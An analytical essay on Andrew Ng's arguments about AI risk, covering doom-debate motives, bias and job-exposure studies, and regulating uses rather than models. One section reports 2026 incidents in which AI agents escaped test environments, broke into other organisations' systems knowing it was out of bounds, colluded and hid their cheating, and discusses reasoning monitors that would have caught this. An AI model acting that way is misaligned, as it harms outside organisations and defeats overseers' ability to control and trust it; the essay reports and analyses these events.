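Ng has also argued that many people benefit from frightening the public. In the Senate statement he said large companies want licensing rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them, non-profits raise money to fight "phantoms" they created, and individuals get attention and speaking fees. A year later, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he added startups that impress investors by saying how dangerous their technology is. He also described a milder process in which someone says something slightly alarming, enjoys the attention, says something stronger, and then feels obliged to stay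 consistent.

Some of this is surely true. A licence that costs a million dollars hurts a small company far more than a giant one, and a giant might support it for that reason. But the charge doesn't fit everyone. In October 2023 Ng told an Australian newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks. Hinton replied, according to Business Insider, that he had left Google "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". Even Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and took Ng's side of the argument, wouldn't call it "lying". VentureBeat quotes him as saying that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried", though wrong.

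Ng has interests too, since expensive rules or a shortage of open models would hurt AI Fund. When he said that fear of extinction was putting teenagers off AI, his evidence came from students on courses designed by Kira Learning, one of AI Fund's companies. He disclosed the connection, and he has been open about his support for open-source software. Having such interests doesn't make Ng or the people he criticises insincere.

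We can't judge how dangerous AI is from people's motives. Ng said much the same in 2024, when he admitted that individual motives are hard to guess and that arguments on the substance should matter most.

### Science fiction and the break-ins of 2026

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. Ng told Bloomberg TV that such warnings were "much more science fiction than science", and wrote the next day that they seemed to come from a well-organised publicity campaign. The Next Web looked into the many posts that followed the resignation and found that people were imitating one another, but saw no sign of coordination.

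Experts still disagreed widely about the risk. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the group behind the 2023 extinction statement, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put it above 10% within a decade, although he considered current models low-risk. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the chance of doomsday at 0%, according to *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026). LeCun had "zero concerns" about extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who supervised Ng's doctorate, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in an interview, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026).

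During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. People debating control now had accidents to argue about, which they had not had in 2023.

These break-ins undermine one of Ng's reasons for thinking a rogue AI so unlikely. He had told the Senate forum that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law and do no harm. But his own newsletter, The Batch, acknowledged in *Halloween 2026* (2026) that in the best-known case the agents recognised that the intrusion was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. The agents also worked together and tried to hide their cheating. This counts against the second step of his estimate, which relies on AI systems to expose one another.

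The break-ins are still a very long way from extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of meaning to hurt anyone. They exploited weaknesses that a skilled human could have found, and in some cases people had already switched off part of the protection. Nothing they did bears on the last step, the ability to kill every human being. Veiga notes that the *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 found early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at a level that would let AI escape human control. The report called the likelihood of such an escape "unusually ambiguous".

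Ng saw no increase in extinction risk. He blamed agents' failures on faulty test environments and poor monitoring, and compared an agent to a hammer, which isn't at fault if he dents the wall with it. But he conceded that today's agents are unpredictable, which weakens the comparison with a hammer. His remedy was better engineering. He opposed a pause because engineers find problems by running systems, so he thought a ten-year pause would delay safety fixes by about ten years. That is true of faults that appear only in stronger models, but researchers could spend a pause fixing faults in existing models.

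The break-ins were the sort of survivable crash that Ng's aircraft comparison depends on, and there was plenty to learn from them. OpenAI said monitors that follow a model's reasoning would have flagged the best-known intrusion more than a day in advance, but it hadn't been using them on those tests. It then added safeguards. In late September it disclosed more hacks, and Ma reports that some happened after those safeguards were in place.

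## The risks Ng accepted and what he asked of those who deploy AI

Ng wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, but he thought it could do harm. In July he mentioned biased systems and lost jobs, and his June 2023 letter, *Existential Risk?*, also listed concentration of power among the risks. In the letter he said he worried more about lost jobs than did the investor Marc Andreessen, whose essay on the benefits of AI he partly endorsed.

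### Less biased than what?

Ng cited no measurement to support his claim that AI systems had become less biased in six months. To check it, someone would have to give the same test to systems from January and July 2023, and the result could depend on the test.

One common test is to change only the name on a résumé. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had several models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with the applicants' race and gender assigned at random. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, and Black men lower ones. The differences could change some applicants' chances of being hired by one to three percentage points.

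Karvonen and Marks (2025) got a different result in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favor of Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Telling the models not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer fixed the bias.

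Models can also show bias in indirect tests even when they pass direct ones. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to pair words with social groups. They found stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in models that gave fair answers to direct questions. Ng's claim could therefore have been true only of what chatbots said openly.

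Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the exact figures are out of date. But because the studies disagree about Black applicants, an employer has good reason to test the system it plans to use, with its own instructions, before trusting any general claim that AI has become fairer.

### What the jobs chart measured

Ng's chart on jobs almost certainly came from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The team included members from the University of Pennsylvania and OpenAI, the two places Ng credited, and found, as he said, that better-paid jobs were more exposed to AI.

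They started with 19,265 tasks in a US database of what people do in 1,016 occupations. For each task, they asked whether a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. A task was directly exposed if something like ChatGPT could do this alone, and partly exposed if it would take extra software built on top of the model. Human raters and GPT-4 scored the tasks separately. The main measure gives partly exposed tasks half weight:

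exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share partly exposed

Suppose a job has ten tasks, of which two are directly exposed and four are partly exposed. The two directly exposed tasks contribute 20% and the four partly exposed tasks, counted at half weight, contribute another 20%, so the job's exposure is 40%.

On this measure, about 80% of American workers were in jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in jobs with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on the weight given to tasks exposed only through additional software, most of which didn't exist yet. By the human ratings, it falls to 3% if those tasks count for nothing and rises to 49% if they count in full.

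The human ratings also show how exposure varied with training and pay:

| Preparation for the job | Examples | Median income | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Dishwashers, food preparation workers | $30,000 | 6% |
| 3–12 months | Bank tellers, customer service representatives | $38,000 | 16% |
| 1–2 years | Electricians, medical assistants | $55,000 | 26% |
| 2–4 years | Graphic designers, database administrators | $77,000 | 47% |
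| Over 4 years | Lawyers, pharmacists | $82,000 | 43% |

Better-paid work scored higher because more of it consists of reading, writing and programming, which language models can help with, unlike manual tasks such as washing dishes. Ng remembered the opposite pattern with factory robots, which mostly threatened lower-paid manual workers. But pay was only a rough guide to exposure. Jobs that people enter through an apprenticeship had a median income of about $56,000 and an exposure of just 4%, and the most highly trained group scored slightly below the group with the next most training.

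Some of the scores are odd. Ng had once picked hairdressing as the hardest industry for AI to change, yet barbers came out as fairly exposed because the method didn't weigh how important each task was to the job. The raters also knew language models better than they knew the occupations they were rating.

A high score doesn't mean that a job will disappear. If AI halves the time it takes to translate a page, translation gets cheaper. Clients might then order twice as many pages and keep every translator busy, or order the same number and need half as many translators. Daniel Rock, the Pennsylvania member of the team that made the chart, was less worried by it than Ng was. He told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's online magazine, that exposure could be good or bad for workers. He thought that displacement would be rare and that much of the talk about it was alarmist.

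### Fewer first jobs

Three years later, the best evidence on employment partly supports both of them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare jobs with different levels of AI exposure. The August 2026 revision, which covers millions of workers up to June 2026, shows no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. The gap was 16% in the November 2025 version. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

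The 19% is a gap relative to less exposed jobs, not the share of young staff that companies fired. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed jobs at about 89. Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer young people. The gap was concentrated in occupations where AI mainly does the work itself, while employment held steady or grew where AI mainly helps people do their work.

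AI may not be the whole cause. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the payroll data. But the gap remains after excluding technology companies and accounting for higher interest rates, which tests two of the most popular alternative explanations.

Other researchers have also found that the problem is getting hired. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary, Kaymak (2026) shows that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but weren't losing jobs any faster. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by five percentage points among graduates with the most exposed degrees. Their earnings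 fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

Fairlie and Wu (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. Unemployment among recent graduates didn't jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, or with older graduates and young people without degrees. This is good evidence against a general collapse in graduate employment. It conflicts less with the Census result than it may seem to, because Fairlie and Wu averaged over all recent graduates, and a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't counted as unemployed.

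Layoff counts are weaker evidence. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count covers only announced layoffs, so it leaves out canceled vacancies and people who left without being replaced. It could also be too high in places, since a company might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026.

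The monthly numbers also vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks job cuts, recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. Goldman estimates that data centers have pushed construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend. But these jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few would suit a laid-off graphic designer.

The worst job losses may still be ahead. Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). Its economists found that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for recessions. They expect the current market, with little hiring and little firing, to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If they are right, a calm year during an investment boom is weak evidence of what would happen in a downturn.

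Ng was right to expect the pressure to fall on office work, but workers' experience has also mattered, which his chart couldn't show. He said society must look after people whose livelihoods AI disrupts, but didn't say how. Rock mentioned wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker has to take a lower-paid job. It wouldn't help a 23-year-old who never got a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

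### Projects to drop and projects to ship

Ng said in both of his Stanford talks that AI Fund drops profitable but unethical projects. In July he said he was sometimes dismayed by how creative people were in thinking up profitable things that should not exist. In October he said he would keep dropping such projects.

Ng didn't name any of the ideas AI Fund rejected. He may have had good reasons, since many of its ideas come from outside partners, and describing a harmful product could help someone else build it. But outsiders can't tell what standard he applies or how often he drops an idea. AI Fund could fix much of this by publishing its reasons for rejecting ideas without giving the details. Even then, the policy would bind only AI Fund, and a founder it turned away could take the idea to another investor.

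At the October seminar, Ng said that teams working on the projects that survive should build and release quickly where little can go wrong, but should not ship things that could cause harm. His example of a safe case was software that inspects bits of metal in factories, where he saw no harm and no risk of bias.

Taken literally, the rule would ban self-driving cars and most medical software, which Ng supports. He presumably meant that the more harm a product could do, the more testing it needs before release. He described one cautious approach, in which large companies try a chatbot on their own employees for a long time before letting customers use it.

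The harder part is knowing which products are safe. A missed crack in a bit of metal hardly matters in a bottle opener but could kill someone in the brakes of a car, although the software and the photographs might look much the same. The text classifier that Ng wrote on stage is harmless when it sorts restaurant reviews, but an employer could use similar code to sort job applications.

### Motors, blenders and general models

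Ng sees AI as a general-purpose technology that can be trivial in one use and dangerous in another, so he thinks governments should regulate its uses. He explained this with the electric motor in his written statement to the Senate forum. The motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car is an application. A regulator can list what might go wrong with a blender, but can say little about the risks of a motor without knowing what it will be used for.

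Ng criticized a recent White House executive order for using the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of risk. He compared this to regulating motors by horsepower. He conceded that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but said either could run a faulty medical device or the machinery in a bioweapons lab. So he would regulate the medical device and the weapon.

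Ng wanted stricter rules for riskier applications, with risk judged by what they do and how many people they reach. A chatbot with 100 million users should face stricter transparency requirements than a research project with 100. He proposed extending a bill on access to social media data to any company that delivers content to a large audience, so that government agencies, academics and journalists could look for problems. He also wanted more money for agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work out which dangers are realistic.

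There are good reasons for this view. A health regulator knows far more about misdiagnosis than about neural networks, and a rule based on model size will miss small models that do harm. Developers who give their software away also can't foresee every use of it.

The main objection is that a general AI model is much closer to a finished product than a motor is. Somebody has to design and build a blender around a motor, but a language model can write a poem, find a flaw in a bank's software or give medical advice as soon as a user asks. Ng's own demonstration at Stanford showed how little work it now takes to turn the technology into an application. If a criminal can turn a general model into a hacking tool by typing a paragraph, the government has no manufacturer of hacking tools to inspect.

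Ng's policy covers part of this problem, because he counts a public chatbot with many users as an application. It leaves out models that a company is still testing or uses only internally. He told the Senate that a system undergoing experiments in a data center, with no end users, is still technology and "essentially a piece of math". The AI agents that broke into other organizations' systems in 2026 did so during tests, so rules that applied only to finished products would have come too late to protect those organizations.

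A flaw in a general model can also spread to every product built on it. If a thousand companies use the same model, it makes sense to test it once for the dangers they all share, and then test each product for its own. American regulators already do something similar with aircraft, certifying engines separately even though an engine carries no passengers by itself. They still have to decide which engines need a certificate, and Ng's complaint about crude measures of size applies to that decision.

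### A relationship coach

One company Ng promoted in the July talk shows how his rules would work in a difficult case. Amorai, renamed Meeno by October, used AI to coach people through romantic relationships. Ng joked that he knew nothing about romance, and AI Fund built the company with Renate Nyborg, a former chief executive of the dating app Tinder.

In the Senate statement, Ng asked whether AI systems that simulate a boyfriend or girlfriend were manipulating people into falling in love with them and then profiting from the "relationship". He feared the public might never find out without some luck.

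A coach is supposed to help the user get along with other people, while a simulated partner takes another person's place. If the coach works well, the user may stop needing it. A company that sells a simulated partner loses income when the user leaves, but a company that sells coaching by subscription also benefits when users keep coming back. A lonely person might also grow attached to a coach that listens patiently and is available at any hour.

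Ng's rule would put a relationship coach in a different category from the metal parts, because bad advice could persuade someone to stay with a violent partner. Before release, the company would need to test how the coach responds to users who describe abuse or talk about suicide, and make sure it sends them to human help. The company would also need to protect what users reveal about partners who never agreed to take part. It should judge the coach by whether users' relationships improve, because judging it by time spent in the app would repeat the mistake Ng criticized at YouTube.

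Ng praised Nyborg at the October seminar for choosing between two software designs in about 30 seconds. He reasoned that another week wouldn't have improved the decision, and that she could fix it the following week if it was wrong. That is sensible for a software design, but a company can't take back advice once someone has followed it and gone home to a dangerous partner.

The example also shows a weakness in basing rules on reach. A regulator that went by user numbers would mostly ignore a new coaching app, which might have only a few thousand users, even though each of them could be confiding something they had told nobody else. The regulator would have to give priority to Ng's other test, what the application does. Neither of his Stanford talks explained what Meeno had to prove before AI Fund let people use it.
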